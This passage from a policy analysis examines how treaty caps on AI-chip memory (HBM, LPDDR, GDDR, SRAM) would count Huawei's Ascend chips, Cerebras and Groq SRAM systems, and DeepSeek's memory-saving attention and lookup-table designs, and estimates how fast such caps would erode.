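Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output makes it possible to compare caps on the same set of chips. Its figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI adds 430,000 910Cs, built with stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs, mostly with Chinese HBM. It assumes that the 950DTs will be a version with 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. For the 910C, the table uses the 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s that *SMC-AI* (2026) gives for Huawei's two-die Ascend 910 package.

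| Chip | Units | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 96 PB | 1.20 million TB/s | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 55 PB | 1.38 million TB/s | 350,000 |
| 950DT (96 GB) | 320,000 | 31 PB | 1.28 million TB/s | 160,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 182 PB | 3.86 million TB/s | 890,000 |
| 950PR's share | 50% | 53% | 31% | 43% |

If the 950PR's memory is not HBM, a cap on HBM capacity would cover 86 PB and miss the other 96 PB, along with 43% of the arithmetic throughput. A party that had reached its HBM limit could keep adding 950PRs for as long as it could make them.

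A cap on all DRAM would count every chip, but its effect on the 950PR would depend heavily on whether it limited capacity or bandwidth. Under a capacity cap, one 950PR would use more of the allowance than one 96 GB 950DT, although the 950DT can do everything the 950PR can and decodes 2.5 times as fast. An allowance of 100 PB would cover about 780,000 950PRs or just over a million 950DTs. A party with enough HBM would have no reason to choose the 950PR, so a capacity cap would steer it towards small, fast memories.

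A bandwidth cap would do the opposite. An allowance of one million TB/s would cover either 250,000 950DTs, with about 126,000 H100-equivalents of arithmetic, or 625,000 950PRs, with about 316,000. Both fleets would generate answers at about the same rate, but the 950PRs could read prompts 2.5 times as fast. They could probably also pre-train a model faster, since the V4 Pro calculations suggest that arithmetic limits pre-training. Huawei recommends the 950DT for training because it says training needs a lot of memory bandwidth, but this describes reinforcement learning, with its long rollouts, better than pre-training.

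Published totals can leave out the same chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 0.3 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents, close to what 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM would provide by themselves. All 1.5 million chips in the table would provide about 1.15 million H100-bandwidth-equivalents. A negotiator who used Epoch AI's estimate as China's total would set the baseline at about a quarter of the right value.

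### How far substitution can go

American companies can also use other memory in place of HBM. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000, which uses GDDR7 and has the same bandwidth (1.6 TB/s) and 4-bit performance (2,000 TFLOP/s). Epoch AI wouldn't be surprised if American AI companies already used the card for prefill. According to the investors' newsletter Convequity, NVIDIA also planned a dedicated prefill chip with GDDR, the Rubin CPX, for late 2026 (*Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*). CXMT lists no GDDR among its products, so Chinese designers would have to rely mainly on LPDDR. A cap that covered HBM and LPDDR but not GDDR would therefore favour the United States.

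The Chinese company Axera makes a smaller inference chip, the AX8860P, that uses only LPDDR5X memory. Patel and Singh calculate that a phone with 77 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate at most 19 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits. The same formula gives a maximum of 46 tokens a second for a 950PR running a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, compared with 114 for a 950DT and 229 for NVIDIA's B200.

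A chip with LPDDR can decode a large model at a speed that many users would accept, especially if the operator spreads the model over more chips, but the cost rises quickly. Matching one 950DT's 4 TB/s would take about three Atlas 350 cards. Tom's Hardware reports roughly $16,000 and 600 watts for each card, so three would cost $48,000 and draw 1,800 watts. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT will sell for about $20,000. The three cards would also use three times as many processor dies as one 950DT, and China has limited capacity to make those too. Epoch AI warns that pairing more arithmetic with each gigabyte could shift Huawei's bottleneck from memory to the factories of SMIC, which makes its processors.

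Reinforcement learning would slow down more than ordinary question answering. If rollout took 64% of each training step on 950DTs, the share measured in *EfficientRollout*, the step could take almost twice as long on the same number of 950PRs.

TrendForce reports that HBM from the grey market typically costs Chinese buyers several times what others pay, and a treaty cap on HBM would have a similar effect on any party that had reached its limit. Three LPDDR cards at $48,000 are expensive compared with a $20,000 HBM chip, but a party that was not allowed to build more HBM chips might still find them worth the price.

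Huawei seems to expect the low-bandwidth line to last. Epoch AI had seen no sign in Huawei's published roadmap that it would repeat the strategy after the 950PR, but *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports a 960PR with 192 GB and 2.4 TB/s alongside a 960DT with 288 GB and 9.6 TB/s. The DT version would then have four times the bandwidth of the PR version, up from 2.5 times in the 950 generation, making the cheaper PR chip less suitable for decode. As with the 950PR, it is unclear whether the 960PR will use LPDDR, HBM or something in between.

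A cap that included LPDDR would also have to count it where it is attached to AI processors, rather than at the DRAM factory. The 96 PB in the 950PRs is as much memory as eight million phones with 12 GB each, and the same factories could supply both. Inspectors there couldn't tell which packages were bound for AI chips.

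## Chips that keep the model in SRAM

If Epoch AI is right about Huawei's Ascend 950PR, the chip uses slower memory in place of HBM. Cerebras, a Californian company, and Groq, whose technology NVIDIA licensed in December 2025, make chips that instead hold the model in SRAM, which is on the processor die itself and is much faster than HBM. A cap on HBM would not cover these chips, and a cap on all DRAM would cover only the ordinary memory in the servers around them.

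### Why on-die memory is fast and small

SRAM normally uses six transistors to store a bit, while DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor, so SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit. But a designer can place SRAM beside the arithmetic units and divide it into thousands of small banks that the chip reads simultaneously. Data from HBM, by contrast, has to enter through the processor's edge.

Cerebras makes each chip from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories print processors. Factories normally cut the wafer into many chips, because a lithography machine can print at most 858 mm² at a time. Cerebras's WSE-3 measures 46,225 mm² and has 84 identical blocks, joined by wiring across the strips where the factory would normally cut. According to *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, SRAM fills half of the chip's area. The SRAM holds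 44 GB, and the chip can read it at 21,000 TB/s.

On those figures, the SRAM stores about 0.015 gigabits per square millimetre. Patel and colleagues give 0.16 for a single HBM3 die, about ten times as much, and a stack has eight or twelve dies. The whole wafer therefore holds only a little more than one 36 GB stack of HBM3E.

NVIDIA's Groq 3 is a chip of ordinary size. NVIDIA lists it with 500 MB of SRAM and 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth. Its LPX rack holds 256 of these chips, for a total of 128 GB of SRAM. According to 3DTested (2026), Samsung makes the chip on a 4-nanometre process, and NVIDIA's deal with Groq was worth $20 billion.

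### How many chips a trillion parameters need

A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up 1,000 GB. The table shows how many chips of each kind are needed to hold them, with no room left for users' conversations, and compares one chip of each kind with an H100.

| | H100 | Cerebras WSE-3 | NVIDIA Groq 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 80 GB | 44 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
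| Arithmetic throughput, 8-bit | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 15,600 TFLOP/s | 1,230 TFLOP/s |
| Chips that hold the model | 13 | 23 | 2,000 |
| One chip in H100s, by capacity | 1 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| One chip in H100s, by bandwidth | 1 | 6,300 | 45 |
| One chip in H100s, by arithmetic | 1 | 7.9 | 0.62 |

A wafer would count as about half an H100 under a treaty limit on memory capacity, but as more than 6,000 H100s under a limit on memory bandwidth.

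The WSE-3's arithmetic speed is less clear than the table suggests. Cerebras advertises 125,000 TFLOP/s. Xie and colleagues explain that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros, and that the wafer reaches 15,600 without skipping. TechRadar used the advertised figure and put the wafer at about 62 H100s, while Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* put it at about 31 because it used the H100's 8-bit speed. Without skipping, the wafer equals eight H100s running at 8 bits or sixteen running at 16 bits.

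Total processing performance (TPP) excludes skipped operations. The WSE-3 has a TPP of about 250,000, just under the registration limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so an owner could keep one WSE-3 without registering it, but not two.

### What the speed is worth

The WSE-3 can do only 0.74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with about 590 for the H100 at 8 bits. Generating a token takes about two operations per byte read when parameters are stored at 8 bits. Arithmetic therefore limits the WSE-3's decode speed even with a single user, and halving its memory bandwidth would not slow decode.

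For a single user, the H100 can do only about 6.7 TFLOP/s of useful work in decode. The wafer can in theory do its full 15,600 TFLOP/s, about 2,300 times as much. With enough users in a batch to keep the H100 busy, the ratio falls to eight. Counting each wafer as a fixed number of H100s would therefore be wrong in at least one of these cases.

A WSE-3 can exchange only 150 GB/s with other hardware, so filling its 44 GB of SRAM takes about 0.3 seconds. This is too slow to reload parameters each time they are needed, so they have to stay on the wafer. Operators split models too large for one wafer by layers, so that the first wafer runs the first layers and passes a small intermediate result to the next.

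A token then passes through the wafers one after another. The arithmetic for a dense model that used all of its trillion parameters for every token would take about 128 microseconds. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) gives the delay between wafers as 5 microseconds, which adds 115 microseconds for 23 wafers. Together, these limit one user to about 4,100 tokens a second, not counting the time the chips take to read the KV cache. Thirteen H100s have enough memory bandwidth for 44 tokens a second.

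Keeping all 23 wafers busy takes at least 23 batches in progress at once. Each batch has its own KV cache, which must share the SRAM with the parameters. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Xie and colleagues estimate a minimum of about 20 systems of one wafer each, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at a time. Forty systems would cost more than $20 million and draw a megawatt. Sixteen H100s could also hold the model and cost about a fortieth as much.

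### Speeds and deployments in 2025 and 2026

The published speeds are much higher than HBM chips normally reach, but most of them are for small models or come from the makers:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a model of about 120 billion parameters, runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 2,000 tokens a second per user, according to the May analysis by Xie and colleagues.
- OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports up to 750 tokens a second for the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed.
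- StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* gives Cerebras's claim of more than 4,400 tokens a second for a 120-billion-parameter model on its newest system.
- NVIDIA's Groq 3 system reached 3,401 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, according to StorageReview. That measurement came from a private test service, while the competing systems were open to the public.

Cerebras (2026) says its new CS-4 system runs models up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* points out that the comparison uses one 120-billion-parameter model and doesn't name the GPU systems. The CS-4 uses the same wafer design at twice the clock speed, so bandwidth doubled to 43 PB/s and capacity stayed at 44 GB. The arithmetic rate is again uncertain. The Next Web gives 25,000 TFLOP/s per wafer without skipping, and doubling the SemiAnalysis figure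 gives 31,000.

HBM chips can also deliver faster service. OpenAI offers a fast version of GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which use HBM. NVIDIA's post *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that this version runs at up to eight times the standard speed, but it gives no figure in tokens per second to compare directly with OpenAI's 750.

Demand for fast service has made SRAM chips a sizeable business. OpenAI has committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras between 2026 and 2028, with an option on another 1,250. In November 2026, CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) reported that Cerebras still lacked the capacity for a broad rollout of Ultrafast. Cerebras had signed Microsoft as a customer, and Oracle expected to offer the service from summer 2027. Techzine's *Nvidia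 expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* names Nebius as the first AI cloud company to buy the LPX.

The OpenAI contract illustrates how each metric would affect a national total. A CS-4 rack has three wafers and draws about 130 kilowatts, so the contract's 750 megawatts would power at most 17,000 wafers. The table compares those wafers with Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips.

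| | 17,000 CS-4 wafers | Huawei's 2026 output | Wafers relative to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 0.75 PB | 182 PB | 0.4% |
| Arithmetic throughput | 270,000 H100-equivalents | 890,000 H100-equivalents | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 730 million TB/s | 3.9 million TB/s | 190 times |

### HBM beside the SRAM

In practice, operators combine SRAM chips with chips that use HBM. NVIDIA runs prefill and the part of decode that reads the KV cache on its Rubin GPUs, and runs the experts on Groq chips. Cerebras now processes prompts on AMD GPUs, according to CNA. A party at its HBM limit would still need some HBM for these designs, but less for each answer.

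V4 Pro's experts, for example, take up about 775 GB in the 4-bit format. Moving them into SRAM would free the HBM of about ten H100s but require around 1,550 Groq 3 chips, or seven racks. A party would accept that exchange only if HBM were very scarce or speed were very valuable.

### Whether anyone trains frontier models this way

The evidence for frontier training on SRAM chips consists of makers' claims. Cerebras advertised that the WSE-3 could train models of up to 24 trillion parameters, using external memory to store them and clusters of up to 2,048 systems. StorageReview describes the CS-4 as designed for frontier training as well as inference. Neither names a frontier model trained on the hardware, and Cerebras's launch post for the CS-4 discusses only inference. NVIDIA presents its Groq system as an inference accelerator and leaves training to Rubin GPUs.

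Wafer-scale chips make little economic sense for pre-training, which is limited by arithmetic, so most of their bandwidth would go unused. At 16 bits, a WSE-3 does about as much arithmetic as sixteen H100s. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one system and its companion server cost $450,000, nearly what sixteen H100s sold for. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, which covers the previous wafer, says the design does less arithmetic per watt and per unit of area than leading GPUs.

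Reinforcement learning could be different, since rollout is mostly decode. A developer could run the longest answers on SRAM chips so that they don't delay the rest of the step.

### A way round an HBM cap with older factories

A state that could not make the most advanced chips would lose little SRAM per wafer. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* gives 18 GB for the first Cerebras wafer, at 16 nanometres, and 40 GB for the second, at 7. The third, at 5 nanometres, has 10% more than the second. Xie and colleagues expect no further gain from the next processes, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Holding a trillion parameters at 8 bits would take 56 wafers at 16 nanometres, 25 at 7 and 23 at 5.

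Wafer-scale chips also tolerate manufacturing flaws. The WSE-3 has 970,000 small cores and uses 900,000 of them, with wiring that routes around the broken ones. According to Xie and colleagues, nearly every wafer is usable, while ordinary processors of the largest size often have yields well below 50%. This tolerance would help a factory with poor yields.

The main drawback of keeping a model in SRAM is that it takes many more wafers, which are scarce for China too. SMIC makes Huawei's processors on roughly 7-nanometre technology. Suppose it cut one wafer into 50 large dies, only a third of them worked, and each 950PR needed two. The wafer would still yield eight 950PRs with 1,024 GB of memory between them, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model. Holding the same model in SRAM would take 25 wafers.

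Those 25 wafers would still provide nearly as much arithmetic per wafer as the 950PRs. At 7 nanometres, a Cerebras wafer does 7,500 TFLOP/s, and the eight 950PRs made from one wafer under these pessimistic assumptions do about 8,000. Better yields would favour the 950PR, because each wafer would give more processors. For a single user of a dense model of that size, the 950PRs could generate at most 13 tokens a second, while the SRAM system could generate up to about 2,500.

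A state under an HBM cap would therefore probably use slower DRAM for most of its work and SRAM for the work that needs speed. To use wafer-scale chips, it would first have to learn to build them. Cerebras had to develop wiring across the cutting strips, custom printing masks for each batch, and a way to deliver 25 kilowatts to one chip and remove the heat. Groq avoids these problems by using chips of ordinary size, but its approach needs thousands of them, connected by very fast links.

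How practical SRAM is as a way round a memory cap depends mostly on how large useful models need to be. A 120-billion-parameter model at 8 bits fits on three 7-nanometre wafers, and Xie and colleagues predicted in May that models of that size would match GPT-5.5 within a year. If they are right, getting round a cap with SRAM would become much more practical.

### Which memory a treaty should count

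SRAM is the hardest case in a question that every memory cap raises. The table gives the main arguments for each type.

| Memory | For counting it | Against counting it |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Most leading AI chips depend on it, and few factories make it | Counting only HBM rewards a switch to other memory |
| GDDR | NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 reaches 1.6 TB/s with it | Gaming computers and consoles use it |
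| LPDDR | It is probably the memory in half of Huawei's 2026 AI chips | Every smartphone and many laptops use it |
| Server DRAM over a fast link | It can store KV caches and idle parameters, which frees HBM | Every ordinary server has it, and the link is slow |
| Flash | High-bandwidth flash could hold a finished model | Phones and computers use ordinary flash for storage |
| SRAM | It can run a model without HBM | Every processor has some, and memory units misjudge it |

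Phones and home computers do not contain HBM, so a treaty could count every stack with almost no burden on the public.

For GDDR and LPDDR, the fairest test is the bandwidth of the device that uses the memory. A server processor with twelve DDR5 modules has about 600 GB/s, and a phone has far less. A treaty that counted memory only on devices with at least 1,000 GB/s would exclude phones, ordinary servers and all but the fastest gaming cards, but still cover the 950PR. A designer could stay under that threshold by building a chip with 950 GB/s, but it would take more than four of them to match the bandwidth of one 950DT. The 1,400 GB/s threshold in the Senate bill is riskier, because one report gives Huawei's Atlas 350 card exactly that bandwidth.

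Server DRAM would overwhelm a cap on memory capacity if the cap counted it. Each Cerebras CS-3 comes with a server that has 6 TB of DDR5 for KV caches, as much memory as 75 H100s, and an LPX rack has 12 TB. The largest external memory that Cerebras offered with the WSE-3 was 1.2 PB, as much as 15,000 H100s. If the cap excluded all server DRAM, a party could use existing software to move data there, but including it would extend the cap to the memory of every cloud company and bank.

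A bandwidth cap handles this far better, because memory behind a slow link adds very little to total bandwidth. The 6 TB of memory beside a CS-3 sends data to the wafer at no more than 150 GB/s, about 4% of an H100's memory bandwidth.

Ordinary flash is too slow to matter, and there is too much of it to count. For high-bandwidth flash, drafters could limit read bandwidth per square millimetre, as the US control on HBM does. They would need to write the limit before the product became common, because a party that had already bought large amounts would resist it.

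Neither a capacity cap nor a bandwidth cap works for chips that keep the model in SRAM. A capacity cap of 100 PB would permit more than two million WSE-3 wafers. A bandwidth cap of one million TB/s would permit only 47, which together have the arithmetic throughput of about 370 H100s. The same bandwidth cap would permit 250,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, which have the throughput of 126,000 H100s. A bandwidth cap would amount to a ban on SRAM-based chips if it counted SRAM, and would exempt them if it didn't.

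The simplest solution is to leave SRAM out of the memory cap and limit these chips by arithmetic throughput. Arithmetic throughput understates their speed for small batches. The parties could add a multiplier to correct for this, but they would have to choose a number between eight and 2,300 for the WSE-3. They would also need to define an SRAM chip. SRAM capacity alone would not distinguish one, because the Groq 3 has 500 MB and Xie and colleagues say that large processors typically have hundreds of megabytes.

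Existing US rules have the same gap. The Groq 3 has a TPP of about 9,800 and no HBM, so it would probably stay below both January 2026 ceilings, for TPP and for DRAM bandwidth. The Senate bill would cover it, but only because its links to other chips carry 2.5 TB/s, more than twice the bill's limit for interconnect bandwidth.

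## Algorithms that need less memory: DeepSeek's designs

A party that reached a memory cap could keep its chips and change its software to use less memory. DeepSeek's published designs show how much this can save. Each of its recent models stores a conversation in less memory than the one before.

The biggest savings are in the KV cache, which in the standard arrangement takes about 250 KB per token for a model with V4 Pro's 61 layers.

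### Multi-head latent attention

The standard cache stores separate keys and values for each attention head. Designers first saved memory by making heads share them, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that this gave worse results than keeping them separate.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the steps. A matrix learned in training compresses each token's data into one short list of numbers, which all the heads share. The chip stores this list and a small extra key that records the token's position. When the model processes a later token, other learned matrices expand the list into keys and values for every head.

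*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) puts V3's cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. Those models have more layers than V3, which explains part of the difference. With V3's 61 layers, the standard arrangement would take 250 KB per token, so MLA itself shrinks the cache by a factor of about 3.6. DeepSeek reports that MLA's quality is comparable to that of attention with separate keys and values.

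The method saves both capacity and bandwidth because the chip stores and reads less data, but expanding the lists takes extra arithmetic. *AMLA* (2025), which adapts the method to Huawei's Ascend 910, finds that it shifts the bottleneck from memory towards arithmetic. That would help a party that is short of memory but not of arithmetic.

### Sparse and compressed attention

DeepSeek's V3.2 model added sparse attention, which reads only the most relevant part of the cache. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that a small component, the indexer, first gives every earlier token a score:

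score = sum over the indexer's heads of w × max(0, q · k)

where q is a short list of numbers for the new token, k is one for the earlier token, and w is the weight of each indexer head. The full attention calculation then uses only the highest-scoring tokens. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) notes that the indexer still scans the whole conversation, but its lists are so short that this costs little. The chip still has to store everything, because any token might score highly next time, so sparse attention saves bandwidth and arithmetic but not capacity.

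V4 also reduces the storage. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer that alternate through most of the model. One merges every four tokens into a single cache entry and uses an indexer to choose which entries to read. The other merges every 128 tokens and reads all the entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

The published dimensions are enough to calculate the size of the cache. Each entry is one list of 512 numbers that serves as both key and value. DeepSeek stores 64 of the numbers at 16 bits and the rest at 8 bits, for a total of 576 bytes. In layers of the first kind, the indexer's key adds 64 bytes, so each layer stores 640 ÷ 4 = 160 bytes per token. Each layer of the second kind stores 576 ÷ 128 = 4.5 bytes per token. About 30 layers of the first kind and 31 of the second come to 4.9 KB per token, which agrees with DeepSeek's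 figure of about 2% of the standard cache.

The saving in bandwidth is even larger. For a conversation of a million tokens, V4 Pro reads about 0.64 GB of cache, mostly indexer keys, for each new token, instead of the standard 250 GB.

### Sharing the cache between layers

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models.

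Most of the model's 40 layers store no long-range cache of their own. In the first half of the model, three layers each store one entry for every two tokens, and the layers after them reuse those entries. In the second half, a single layer stores one entry per token for all twenty layers. Together, these four layers store 2.5 entries per token. DeepSeek also reduced the stored numbers to 4 bits each. Each entry then takes 288 bytes, including the scaling factors the format needs, and its indexer key takes another 68. That is 356 bytes per entry, or 890 bytes per token.

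The loss in quality is hard to isolate. DeepSeek calls the loss from 4-bit storage marginal. V4.1-Flash scores higher than V4-Flash on most tests, but it is also nearly twice as large and was trained on better data, which could hide a loss from compression. On LongBench-V2, a test of long documents, the base version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, about the same as V4-Flash (44.7) and well below V4 Pro (51.5). DeepSeek also warns that the indexer may choose the wrong entries in situations its tests did not cover.

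### Fewer bits for the cache and the parameters

Other groups shrink the cache of existing models by rounding its numbers. Google's *TurboQuant* (2025) is one such method. Rounding works badly when a few numbers in a list are much larger than the others. As *PolyKV* (2026) describes it, TurboQuant first applies a random rotation, which spreads the large values across the whole list, and then rounds each number to the nearest of a few fixed levels. The error has an upper bound:

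D ≤ (√3 × π ÷ 2) ÷ 4ᵇ

where D is the average squared error as a share of the list's squared length, and b is the number of bits. Each extra bit cuts the bound to a quarter, and at 3 bits it is about 4%.

According to *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026), TurboQuant compresses the cache 5.3-fold, from 16 bits to 3, with negligible loss of accuracy. That would shrink the standard 250 KB to about 47 KB, so the chip would store and read less. The paper also reports a proof that rounding can't do much better if it treats each list separately. Rounding saves less on a cache that is already compact. On V4.1-Flash, going from 4 bits to 3 would save only about another quarter.

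The table shows the cache after each method. The percentages compare it with a standard cache for the same number of layers.

| Method | Model | Cache per token | Share of standard | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cache | 61 layers, as in V4 Pro | 250 KB | 100% | – |
| Rounding to 3 bits | The same, projected | 47 KB | 19% | Capacity and bandwidth |
| MLA | DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 28% | Capacity and bandwidth |
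| MLA and sparse attention | DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 50 KB | 20% | Mainly bandwidth |
| Merged tokens | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 4.9 KB | 2% | Capacity and bandwidth |
| Merged tokens, shared layers, 4 bits | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.5% | Capacity and bandwidth |

The V3.2 figure comes from DeepSeek's statement that V4 Pro's cache is 10% of V3.2's at a million tokens. Sparse attention doesn't explain why V3.2's cache is smaller than V3's, so V3.2 probably stores its cached numbers at a lower precision.

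Methods from different groups don't always combine easily. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) projected that MLA and 4-bit storage together could shrink the cache 11-fold, but could not demonstrate MLA's benefit because of problems with MLA's software.

Storing parameters in fewer bits also shrinks them, as with V4 Pro's 4-bit experts. DeepSeek simulated the rounding during the last stage of training so that the model could adapt to it. The smaller parameters need less memory capacity and bandwidth, but they don't yet speed up the arithmetic, because existing chips multiply these 4-bit parameters no faster than 8-bit ones.

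### Moving stored knowledge to ordinary DRAM

Some of the knowledge a model stores only needs to be recalled, such as which words usually follow a famous name. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) moves part of this knowledge into a lookup table called Engram. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into an address. The software fetches the numbers stored there, and the model weights them according to context.

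The address depends only on the text, so the server can work out which entries the chip will need before the calculation starts. It can send them from ordinary DRAM while the chip works on earlier layers. Experts can't be sent early like this, because the router chooses them only when the token reaches their layer. Cheng and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 3% with a table of 100 billion parameters in the server's DRAM.

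The researchers tested quality on two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, the same amount of arithmetic per token, and the same training text. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. The other had a 5.7-billion-parameter table in place of 17 of its 72 routed experts. It scored 60.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 57.4 for the ordinary model, and 55.9 compared with 50.9 on a set of reasoning problems. In smaller models, the researchers could move about 60% of the parameters that are idle on any one token into tables before quality fell to the level of the ordinary model. For a model of 9.9 billion parameters, that would cut the parameters in HBM by more than half.

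V4.1-Flash uses this design at full scale. Its tables hold 196 billion parameters (196 GB), in addition to the 552 billion in the main model. Each token needs only about 12 KB from the tables, so even at 323,000 tokens a second, the prefill ceiling calculated earlier for V4 Pro on sixteen H100s, the traffic would be about 4 GB/s. A cap on HBM would therefore miss the tables, a bandwidth cap would barely affect them, and a capacity cap would count them only if it included server DRAM.

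Operators can move the tables to even cheaper memory or storage. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping them in a pool of memory that several servers share. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) cites an option to keep V4.1's tables on disk when a machine is short of memory.

The method does not help training in the same way. During training, Cheng and colleagues spread the tables over the chips' own memory. DeepSeek also keeps the tables there when V4.1-Flash generates attempts for reinforcement learning.

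The cache of an idle conversation can also be moved out of HBM. DeepSeek keeps V4.1-Flash's main cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so a user who returns the next day doesn't have to wait for the model to process the whole conversation again. Compressing the cache makes this much more practical. The standard cache for 100,000 tokens is 25 GB and would take 8 seconds to cross a 25-gigabit link, while V4.1-Flash's is 89 MB and needs about 0.03 seconds.

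### How fast a fixed cap would erode

The erosion rate is the yearly fall in the memory needed for the same work at the same quality. DeepSeek's models allow a rough estimate. The base version of V4-Flash (April 2026) beats the base version of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks, and V3.2 was developed from V3 (December 2024), so V4-Flash is probably at least as good as V3.

V3's parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. V4-Flash's 284 billion parameters take up about 146 GB if the expert parameters are stored at 4 bits each, and its cache takes up about 3.5 KB per token. The table gives the combined size of the parameters and the cache for three workloads.

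| Users served at once | V3 | V4-Flash | Reduction in 16 months | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 users, 1,000 tokens each | 678 GB | 146 GB | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100 users, 100,000 tokens each | 1,370 GB | 181 GB | 7.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1,000 users, 100,000 tokens each | 7,670 GB | 496 GB | 15-fold | 7.8-fold |

The low end could drop to about a twofold reduction per year for short conversations, because an operator could have rounded V3's own parameters to 4 bits. A reasonable range is therefore two- to eightfold a year, with about fourfold in the middle. At fourfold a year, a party could do 16 times as much work under the same cap after two years.

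This estimate is based on one company's models and on benchmarks that the company ran itself. DeepSeek has focused more on saving memory than most developers have, so the average developer's rate may be lower. But the calculation leaves out the ways in which V4-Flash is better than V3, which would make the true rate higher.

Memory savings will probably slow down. With 1,000 users and 100,000 tokens each, V4.1-Flash needs about 280 GB for its parameters, if its experts are stored at 4 bits as in V4, and only 89 GB for its cache. Removing the cache entirely would therefore save only about a quarter of the total. Parameters at 4 bits can shrink at most fourfold more, to 1 bit each. After that, large savings would have to come from smaller models or from moving parameters out of HBM.

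A bandwidth cap would also become less effective over time. To generate one token for a single user in a short conversation, V3 reads about 37 GB of parameters and V4-Flash about 9 GB, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The reduction would be much larger for long conversations because of sparse attention.

### Comparison with a cap on operations

Better algorithms also reduce the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. This range overlaps heavily with the one for memory, although the memory estimate covers serving users rather than training.

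DeepSeek's models allow a more direct comparison, and memory falls faster in each case:

- From V3 to V4-Flash, the parameters that the model uses for each token fell from 37 billion to 13 billion. This cuts the arithmetic by 2.8 times, while the memory for parameters fell 4.6-fold.
- For conversations of a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 7% of its cache.
- V4.1-Flash's base version roughly matches V4 Pro's on general tests, though it is weaker on factual recall. By the method used earlier for V4 Pro, its pre-training took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 9.7 × 10²⁴, a reduction of 2.2 times. Its parameters take up about a third as much HBM.

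A cap on memory may therefore lose its effect somewhat faster than a cap on arithmetic, at least while developers are still finding easy savings in the cache. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either rate, so it isn't enough reason by itself to choose one cap over the other. Either cap would need regular tightening to stay effective.

### Would developers spend the savings?

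One reply is that developers will use whatever memory they save, so a cap would still restrict them. DeepSeek's record supports the first part of this argument. After compressing the cache, DeepSeek raised its models' maximum conversation length to a million tokens and built V4 Pro with more than twice as many parameters as V3.2. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, plus its tables.

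But developers use the memory they save because they benefit from it. For example, DeepSeek ran early experiments with teams of agents, which keep several conversations open at once. On the programming test ProgramBench, teams produced a nearly perfect result in up to 30% of attempts, compared with 20% for a single agent. A party that used its savings this way would still be short of memory, but it would have more capable AI under the same cap. If the treaty's purpose is to limit what AI can do, the cap would be less effective.

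### Do the savings help everyone equally?

If a cap is meant to keep two rivals level, memory savings that reach both do little harm. The methods do spread between companies. DeepSeek publishes its models and reports, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies a Qwen model from Alibaba that has the same kind of lookup table. DeepSeek based its own 4-bit cache format on NVFP4.

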